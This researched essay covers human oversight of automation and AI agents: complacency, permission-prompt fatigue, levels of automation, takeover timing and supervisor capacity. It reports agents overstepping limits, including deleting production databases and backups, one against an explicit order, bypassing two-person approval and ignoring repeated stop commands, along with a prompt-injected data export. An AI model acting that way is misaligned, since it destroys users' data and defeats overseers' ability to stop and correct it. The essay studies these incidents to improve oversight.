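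Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program was consistent. So the people in the main experiment could see the failures, but gave their attention to the other tasks.

That may have been reasonable. The human factors researcher Neville Moray later objected that missing a failure isn't enough to call an operator complacent, since even someone who looks at the best possible intervals will miss some. One would have to show that the operator looked less often than she should have. This experiment's instructions also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. But both groups received the same instructions, and the group that caught more failures apparently found time for the gauges without doing significantly worse at the other tasks.

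The automation in the experiment also failed between two and seven times every ten minutes, far more often than any acceptable autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that the problem could persist with automation that is more than 99 percent reliable, but they didn't test this. The participants weren't experienced operators, and had practiced the three tasks together for only ten minutes. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that experts become complacent as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

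### Trust that matches the machine

A supervisor may be right to check a very reliable machine less often. Her trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the machine is. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help. An unreliable early version can lead to disuse of a whole type of device, as when Air Inter decided to do without ground-proximity warnings after many false alarms.

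In the model of the developer and her agent, underestimating the failure rate can waste as much time as overestimating it. The agent fails once in five hours on average. If she believes it fails only once in 50 hours, she looks every 77 minutes and loses 8.5 minutes per hour, compared with 4.9 if she knew the true rate. If she believes it fails twice an hour, she looks every 8 minutes and also loses 8.5. The two losses are no longer equal if an undetected failure can do more harm than wasting the agent's work.

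Workload and risk also affect whether people rely on automation, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and individuals differ so much that their choices are hard to predict. A machine's record can mislead a supervisor because it covers only the kinds of work the supervisor has seen. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested exceeded their instructions much more often when changing live services than when tidying issue lists. A developer who has come to trust an agent with issue lists has learned little about how it will handle a deployment.

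The way a machine presents its work can also raise trust without improving the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants and the agent together tried to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and they got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, one participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the agent had added only two.

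For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. With 12 participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but they suggest that a display should not be judged by how confident its users feel.

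### What users do with permission prompts

A coding agent that asks permission before an action lets its supervisor check the action while she can still prevent damage. But she has to answer many of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of them. The company describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent.

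Many users stop answering prompts at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. They also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

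Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the sampling model, experienced users have lengthened the interval between checks. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so they usually don't wait long to see the result.

The figures are weaker evidence that experienced users watch closely, because someone who lets the agent do more also has more to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that the user noticed something, but there is no record of the errors she missed.

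Some of those errors turn up in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a short command that runs a script without showing what the script would do. Such reports leave out the times when automatic approval did no harm.

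### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

A 97 percent approval rate could mean that people aren't paying attention, or that 97 percent of the requests are fine. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and two people review them.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 12 of 980 | 28 of 980 |
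| All requests approved | 97% | 97% |

The two reviewers approve requests at the same rate, but the inattentive one lets through nine times as many harmful requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

Independent experts could label a sample of real requests, but they wouldn't always agree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged whether 125 agent actions were risky reached an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The alternative is to plant plainly harmful requests and count how many of them people reject.

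In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers took part in what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

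That is strong evidence of inattention among these testers. They were working in a test environment, though, and may have cared less about it than about their own files. The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, but the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

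Even if real users were equally inattentive, we couldn't tell from that how many of the requests they review are harmful. A reviewer who rejects 13.6 percent of harmful requests could reject 3 percent of all requests whether none of them were harmful or as many as 22 percent were. The true share is probably much nearer zero for routine coding, but it will be higher where instructions are vague, as they were for many of the agents Ji and colleagues tested.

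Anthropic also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. Users see plans less often than requests to approve a command, and someone who knows what she wants can judge a plan more easily. Plans may also be wrong more often, or just not to her taste.

### When the prompt leaves out what matters

An attentive reviewer can still approve a harmful request if she can't tell that it is harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer would need to know the file's history to see that sending it would break the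 user's rule.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each review six harmful and six legitimate requests. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
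| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of all the steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

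These reviewers still did much better than Anthropic's testers, although the danger was often harder to see. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the reviewers probably did better partly because they expected danger. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, and the reviewers had no other task. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command among many harmless ones while trying to get something else done.

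Better information also takes longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the short description. A developer who rarely finds anything wrong has little reason to keep spending that time.

A supervisor may also look only where the agent is looking. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. The participants did half of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing the other half. They could stop a recording if they disagreed with the agent. People avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors than alone with 10 of the 16 designs, and less often with two. With the ticked boxes, for example, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent.

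But supervisors were slightly less likely to report noticing anything manipulative. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent chose. They often avoided a trick by stopping the agent at its first unexpected move, which works only if the agent makes one.

### Testing the person who watches

Airport supervisors insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures for security staff to find. Two recent papers recommend a similar practice for people who oversee AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and tracking whether users still ask for more information when the stakes rise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes inserting fake failures among the approval requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends limiting how many requests each person reviews in a given period.

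Planting errors would measure reviewers' attention on the job instead of in a laboratory. It might also improve their attention, because a reviewer who finds a real or planted problem every day has a reason to keep looking. People in the gauge experiment also watched better when they couldn't form a fixed opinion of the program. But every planted error adds to the reviewer's work, and the method covers only the kinds of error someone has thought to plant.

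An organization can also send people fewer approval requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic wrote that it was no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

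A supervisor who gets fewer prompts has more time for each one. But a check that consistently catches 89 percent of dangerous commands resembles the gauge program that consistently caught 14 of 16 malfunctions, or 87.5 percent. The people supervising that program had other work, and they missed many of the malfunctions it didn't catch.

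## Who decides, and how the supervisor takes over

A supervisor who spots a problem needs both the authority and the time to step in before it does damage. A permission prompt gives her both, because the agent waits for her answer. An agent in auto mode usually doesn't wait. Engineers have been ranking such arrangements since the 1970s.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known ranking comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators, where the table filled three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), reproduces.

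| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves every decision and action to the person |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if she asks |
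| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

If the supervisor of a lunar arm is away from her desk, an arm at level 5 waits for her approval, while an arm at level 6 picks up the rock once her time to veto runs out. From level 7 upward, the arm may make exactly the same decisions and movements, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what it tells her and when. At level 8 it reports only if she asks, so she has to know that there is something to ask about. At level 9 the machine selects what to report, as a coding agent does when it writes its own summary. A single number therefore describes both who decides on the command and how much the machine reports back.

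Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions and gave each its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies their model to two imaginary arms.

| Function | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: scans the ground by itself | Low: she aims the camera |
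| Analyzing it | High: estimates each rock's weight | Low: she judges the rocks by eye |
| Choosing an action | Medium: suggests one rock | Low: she picks the rock |
| Carrying it out | Low: she steers the hand | High: grasps and stows the rock by itself |

An engineer rating each arm's automation with a single number might put both near the middle, although their supervisors have almost opposite jobs. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by its effects on the person, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

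Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) shows why the separation matters. In the experiment, thirty people did a simulated control task, sharing the work in various ways with automation that failed several times. While the automation worked, people benefited most from letting it carry out the actions. But after a failure, they recovered less well if they hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves.

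### What a single scale hides

Sheridan and Verplank meant their table of automation levels to apply to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues object that later researchers stretched it to cover whole jobs. On the same job, a coding agent may edit files without asking, propose a database change for approval, and leave the release to the developer, so no single level describes the whole job.

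They also doubt that the levels can be ranked. Suppose an arm shows its supervisor three rocks and lets her choose, which puts it at level 3. If she can't see the ground and the arm has left out the most interesting rock, its filtering has affected the result more than her choice has. The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous, because it can mean needing no help or being free from direction. An arm that can do the entire job but moves only when she tells it to is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second.

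They mainly object that a scale of independence hides how the person and the machine depend on each other. The supervisor needs the arm's ranking of the rocks, its confidence and its progress. The arm needs her preferences, limits and approval. They think optional help, such as a warning that the job is running late, often separates a great team from a good one. *Coactive Design*, an earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, adds that help requires matching abilities on both sides. A supervisor who notices soft ground can help only if the machine's planning program can accept that fact.

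One defense of the levels is that Sheridan and Verplank were describing possible designs, not telling engineers which to build. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. In *Enough Fluff*, a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kaliardos (2022) accepts levels for description but finds them of little use for designing or approving aircraft. Approving a design can mean analyzing hundreds of functions in detail, and a category would hide that detail. He makes the same point about the car industry's six levels, which run from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully automated). Even his coarse breakdown of driving has 24 combinations of function and circumstance, each of which could be assigned to the person or the machine.

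Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, goes further and defends the levels as an aid to design. In his model, more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle, much as in the 1999 experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning studied more realistic work, the control of complex industrial processes, and found that such models were little help in predicting how well operators performed. In the same debate, Sheridan expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. The laboratory evidence for the trade-off in Wickens's model is a reason to test how people cope with failures, but a designer can't use it to choose the level for a particular control room.

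### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) keeps a single scale but defines each level by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Runs the whole job, with the agent's help on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
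| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Can only watch the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Their levels describe a whole task, and the "user" can be another AI agent. They also separate autonomy from ability. A developer can require a capable agent to consult its user often, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow job. Like the defenders of the 1978 scale, they present their examples as descriptions, not design recommendations.

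A lower level of autonomy doesn't always mean less risk. Feng and colleagues point out that if an agent at level 4 can do something dangerous after one easy approval, it is about as risky as an agent at level 5 that does it without approval. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 at both low and high autonomy, though the failures took different forms with more autonomy. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent may have acted on its own mistake before anyone reads about it.

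### The steps of a takeover

Johnson and colleagues noticed a gap in the 1978 table. In one version of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the table lists no function for stopping. How much time is plenty depends on everything that has to happen between the first sign of trouble and the end of the danger:

time needed = notice + understand + choose + act + take effect

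A takeover succeeds only if this total is shorter than the time until the damage is done.

Suppose the lunar arm is swinging a rock toward its own camera and will hit it in 10 seconds. The picture takes 1.5 seconds to reach the supervisor. She needs 2 seconds to notice the danger, 3 to understand it, 1 to decide and 0.5 to press "stop". Her command takes another 1.5 seconds to arrive. That makes 9.5 seconds, so she saves the camera with half a second left. If the signals go through relay satellites and take 3 seconds each way, the same response takes 12.5 seconds and she is too late.

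Taking over by hand is harder than stopping the machine. SUPERMAN's operators could interrupt the computer by pulling on the master arm, but by then the slave arm had moved and the two arms no longer matched. The computer had to remove the mismatch before the operator could safely continue. Similarly, a developer who takes over a half-finished change from a coding agent has to work out which files the agent has already altered before she can go on.

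Researchers have measured takeover time most often in automated cars, usually from the car's request until the driver first steers or brakes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device.

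These figures measure only part of the takeover. The request spares drivers much of the work of noticing a problem, and they can grab the wheel before they understand what is wrong. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In a study of non-urgent takeovers by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A car that hands over after a fixed time will therefore sometimes do so before the driver is ready, so it also needs a way to stop safely by itself.

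### Two tenths of a second in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary (NTSB, 2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and fails to predict her path |
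| 1.2 | The system recognizes the danger, but a built-in delay holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | A warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent needless braking after false alarms. The design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the system didn't warn her until the delay was over.

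The measured takeover times show how late that was. If v is the car's speed, t the driver's response time and a the rate of braking, the distance needed to stop is

vt + v²/(2a)

The car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour, or 19.7 meters per second. With the average response time of 2.7 seconds and firm braking at 7 meters per second squared, it needed about 81 meters to stop: 53 before the brakes were applied and 28 while braking. At its original speed, the car covered 81 meters in 4.1 seconds, so a warning had to sound at least that long before the impact. That left the system about a second and a half after first detecting Herzberg to determine that she was in danger. Warning the operator about every object the radar picked up would have produced many false alarms.

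The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone during the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency. An attentive operator would have noticed Herzberg without a warning, but the design offered almost no protection if the operator was inattentive, and Uber could have expected that to happen sooner or later.

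### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a person who rarely has to take over may do it badly. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch a machine that nearly always works, and take control when an unusual problem comes up that it can't handle. She therefore has to deal with the hardest cases without regular practice on easier ones.

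An experienced operator who supervises an automated process gradually loses her skill at controlling it because she rarely uses that skill. She also lacks the current picture of the process that she would build up by controlling it by hand. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have time to do this.

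The problem may not show in the first generation of supervisors, since they learned the work by hand before the automation arrived. Their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the most training. She suggests that operators take manual control for short periods during a shift, or practice in a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need general strategies for diagnosing faults.

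Studies of pilots support part of this argument. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who make more landings, generally flew more precisely than long-haul pilots. Pilots had chosen or been assigned to these jobs, so the groups may also have differed in ways other than practice.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found more mixed results among 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and handling the controls were mostly intact, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of the airplane's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures. The study didn't follow pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.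 But it suggests that a few minutes of hand flying won't preserve everything a takeover requires, since pilots must understand the situation and choose what to do before they touch the controls.

Another way to keep people in practice is to share control, so that the driver and the machine both act on the steering wheel and each senses the other's forces. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether this is better than trading control back and forth. They list loss of skill and loss of awareness among six pitfalls of automation. Shared control may reduce both because the driver never stops driving, but the driver then loses much of the free time that automation was supposed to provide. They agree that trading control suits simple surroundings and that sharing it has the advantage in moderately complex ones.

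### When nobody can react in time

PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses depend on, lost its production database in 2026 to a coding agent that was doing a routine job on a test system. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains. The token also carried the power to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. (The instruction hadn't enforced the intended limit to the test system, as Ji and colleagues note.)

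A developer watching the screen would have had to read the command, realize that it reached live data, decide to stop it and press a key within those nine seconds. The 2.7-second average for drivers is a poor guide here, because a driver can see at a glance that a car is drifting out of its lane, while a deletion command can look like routine cleanup.

A supervisor may notice a problem, understand it and choose the right response in time, yet still fail to stop the machine. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built with the OpenClaw software begin deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. A stop message is more text for the agent to process, and the agent may not act on it, whereas ending the program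 works regardless of how the agent responds to messages.

Stopping the agent may also leave its earlier actions running. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it. Ending the program wouldn't have recalled the technicians already on the road.

Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and classified 54 of them as high autonomy. These are counts of published reports, so they don't measure how often such failures happen, but they show that the problem extends well beyond one company's database.

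People can't become much faster, so designers have to give them more time or limit the damage. Reversible actions give them more time. If a hosting service keeps deleted databases for a week, the owner has a week to notice instead of nine seconds. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them with the same token it uses to delete the database. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Some actions can't be undone. Another agent, exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and had no way to restore the person's place.

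Limited permissions work even if no one notices a problem. A token valid only on the test system would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. A written rule is weaker because the agent can break it. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite an explicit order to change nothing. An agent can also end up with more permissions than anyone intended. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person approval that production changes normally required, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

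Requiring approval in advance removes the time limit on stepping in. At a financial company, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked routine. The export didn't need approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left. A person might have approved the request anyway, as many people do when prompts are frequent. Approvals are therefore best kept for irreversible actions that the agent sometimes has a good reason to take, since permissions can block the ones it never needs.

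### When to take control back, and when to return it

When trouble develops more slowly, the supervisor can choose how to respond. If an agent has just made two mistakes on a long project, for example, she can take over, check its work more closely or let it continue. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) treat this choice as an optimization problem. Their model switches between letting the AI work alone and having a person direct the work with the AI's help. The person is more reliable but costs more.

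The central assumption is that mistakes come in clusters, because an agent may build on its own errors. An incorrect belief about a project can lead to a wrong edit, whose confusing results lead to another incorrect belief. In a simplified form of the model,

incident rate = baseline + (1 − e) × remaining effect of past incidents

where e is the supervisor's checking effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 incidents per hour, and each incident adds 1 per hour, an effect that halves every 30 minutes. Right after one incident, the rate is 1.2 without checking and 0.7 with an effort of 0.5. After two hours without another incident, the rate is about 0.26 even without checking. A person's help is then worth less than it was right after the incident, which is a reason to return control to the AI.

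The policy also sets how strongly to push for a switch, based on the project's quality and the history of incidents. Its score rises with progress and a good final result, and falls with operating costs, checking, instability and each handover. The handover penalty discourages switching back and forth after every small change in risk.

Yan and colleagues trained a learning program on a simulated project and compared its policy's scores with those of simpler policies. Higher scores are better, and the units have no meaning outside the simulation.

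| Policy | Score starting with the AI alone | Score starting with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, using the timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switches, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switches | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Switching control based on recent incidents gave the best result, whether the person or the AI started in control. When switches were not timed this way, a policy that started with the person did worse than leaving her in charge throughout. The best division of work depended heavily on the assumed conditions. When the project started with the AI alone, the person was in control 0.9 percent of the time if incidents had half the usual tendency to cause more incidents, and 73.6 percent if they had one and a half times that tendency. Raising the fixed cost of her time from 75 to 125 percent of the usual value reduced her share of the time in control from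 76.0 to 13.7 percent.

Some evidence from real agents suggests that mistakes cluster. In recorded coding sessions and a separate benchmark, models that used the history of incidents predicted later ones better than models that didn't. The coding test was small, with 52 incidents in 78 sessions, and its labels were provisional. It also shows only that past incidents help predict later ones. The benefit of human checking is an assumption built into the simulation.

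The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of every incident promptly, though the monitors and reviewers in earlier experiments often didn't. It leaves out Bainbridge's concern that she would lose skill after a long absence. If it included that loss, it might favor giving her some of the work even when the AI is doing well.

Nor does the model cover emergencies. The policy sets the rate of switching, not the exact moment. At a rate of ν per minute, the probability of a switch within h minutes is

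1 − e^(−νh)

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With an average wait of one minute, the probability of a switch within nine seconds is only about 14 percent. Yan and colleagues therefore leave immediate overrides outside the model, and treat permissions and the separation of test systems from live ones as the first line of defense.

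## One supervisor, many machines

A machine that needs its supervisor for only a few minutes an hour leaves her free to look after others. Sheridan expected that one command station could supervise many remote robots. How many machines a supervisor can manage depends on how long each one works without her and how much of her time it takes when it can't.

### The fan-out estimate

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the supervisor turns to something else. Interaction time is how long she then needs to get it working well again, including time spent thinking. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, illustrate neglect time with an imaginary robot that travels in the direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The same robot has a shorter neglect time if the trees are closer together, so neglect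 time depends on the task as well as the machine.

Fan-out is the number of machines one supervisor can keep working effectively. Let N be the neglect time and I the interaction time. Each machine needs her for I minutes out of every N + I, which is a fraction I/(N + I) of her time. Her whole time is therefore enough for

fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

With a neglect time of 30 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes, the fan-out is 30/5 + 1 = 7 machines. After the supervisor has dealt with one machine, she has 30 minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough time to deal with six others.

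Raising this number by making N longer doesn't always help, as Olsen and Goodrich point out. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so its neglect time goes up while it gets less done. A robot that reasons for itself might run for hours, but if she has to write its instructions in formal logic, the interaction time could grow even more. Some limits don't depend on her. Seven robots can't find two targets any faster than two robots, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way.

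### Why the estimate is too high

The formula assumes that the seven machines need her one after another, like patients with appointments. In practice two of them may stop at the same moment, and the second has to wait. The simplest queueing model shows how much this matters. It lets both times vary at random around their averages. With m machines, the probability that none of them needs her at a given moment is

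1 / Σ [m!/(m − k)!] (I/N)^k

where the sum runs over k from 0 to m. For seven machines this comes to 0.185, so she is busy 81.5 percent of the time and deals with 0.815/5 = 0.163 machines per minute. Each machine then gets her attention once every 7/0.163 ≈ 43 minutes. Work and interaction account for 35 of those minutes, and the machine spends the other 8 in the queue. On average fewer than five of the seven are working by themselves, compared with six under the perfect timetable.

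She also has to notice that a machine needs her, and then recall what it was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = N/(I + W) + 1

W is the time a machine waits in the queue plus the time it waits because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell count the time the supervisor spends recalling the context as part of the interaction, since no one can tell from a record of mouse clicks when she has finished recalling it. The table adds these delays to the example one at a time.

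| Added to the estimate | Total minutes per machine | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alone | 5 | 7 |
| 1 minute to recall the context | 6 | 6 |
| 4 minutes in the queue | 10 | 4 |
| 5 minutes before she notices | 15 | 3 |

The four-minute wait in the queue comes from the queueing model, applied to four machines that need six minutes each. The other two delays are assumptions. Together, the delays cut the estimate from seven machines to three, although the machines are no worse than before.

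The corrected formula is only a rough guide, because it counts the time a machine spends in the queue as if it used up the supervisor's time, when she is busy with another machine. She could take on a fourth machine if she accepted that all of them would stand idle for longer. That may be acceptable for a mapping robot, which can wait five minutes for its next instruction, but not for a drone flying into an area covered by enemy missiles.

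### Four drones and twelve operators

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation where each participant supervised four armed drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. The drones flew their planned routes automatically. The participant had to watch their progress, change the plans when something unexpected happened, and approve the arming and firing of weapons. Each of the 12 participants completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

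Each participant used one of four displays, with three people on each. The first listed the schedule as a table, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to avoid them. With the fourth, the system armed and fired automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

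Most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones, occurred because nobody had noticed that a drone needed attention. Typically, a drone kept circling because its operator had forgotten to give it the next order. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder sessions into the formula, the estimated fan-out fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with the automatic display, which took over much of the routine work, though its users still overlooked problems.

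Participants whose display recommended changes did surprisingly badly. They spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Following a recommendation sometimes removed one conflict and created another. In the harder sessions, they did not effectively control even their four drones.

With three people per display, chance could explain some of the differences between displays. Everyone also supervised four drones, so the experiment didn't test how well people could handle three or seven. The percentages describe how much the formula's answer changes, and adding any wait to the formula always lowers its answer. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the delay is more useful, because it suggests that a designer should improve the report channel before trying to speed up the operator.

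### A hundred robots in the field

In November 2021, one commander directed more than 100 ground and air robots at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, during the last field exercise of OFFSET, a program of the military research agency DARPA. The engineer Julie Adams and colleagues used physiological sensors to estimate the commander's workload. It often went above their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

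The formula makes this seem impossible because it assumes that each robot needs its own instructions. On that assumption, a robot that took even one minute of the commander's time would have to run for an hour and a half without attention. But the commander at Fort Campbell called plays, much as in Miller and Parasuraman's design, and one play set many robots in motion. The number of groups that needed separate decisions would be a better count for this purpose. The ratio also leaves out the crew who looked after the robots on the ground, and it comes from a practiced commander, so it is more useful for showing what is possible than for planning.

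### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant.

The 70 Waymo assistants answer requests from the 3,000 cars but don't watch them, as the company explained to US Senator Edward Markey. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) nevertheless describes the assistants as overseeing the cars. A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation. An available assistant with the right training answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a common pool. The car keeps driving itself and often resolves the question before the answer arrives. Markey had sent questions to seven companies, and of the published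 replies from Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Waymo, only Waymo's gives figures for both staff and vehicles.

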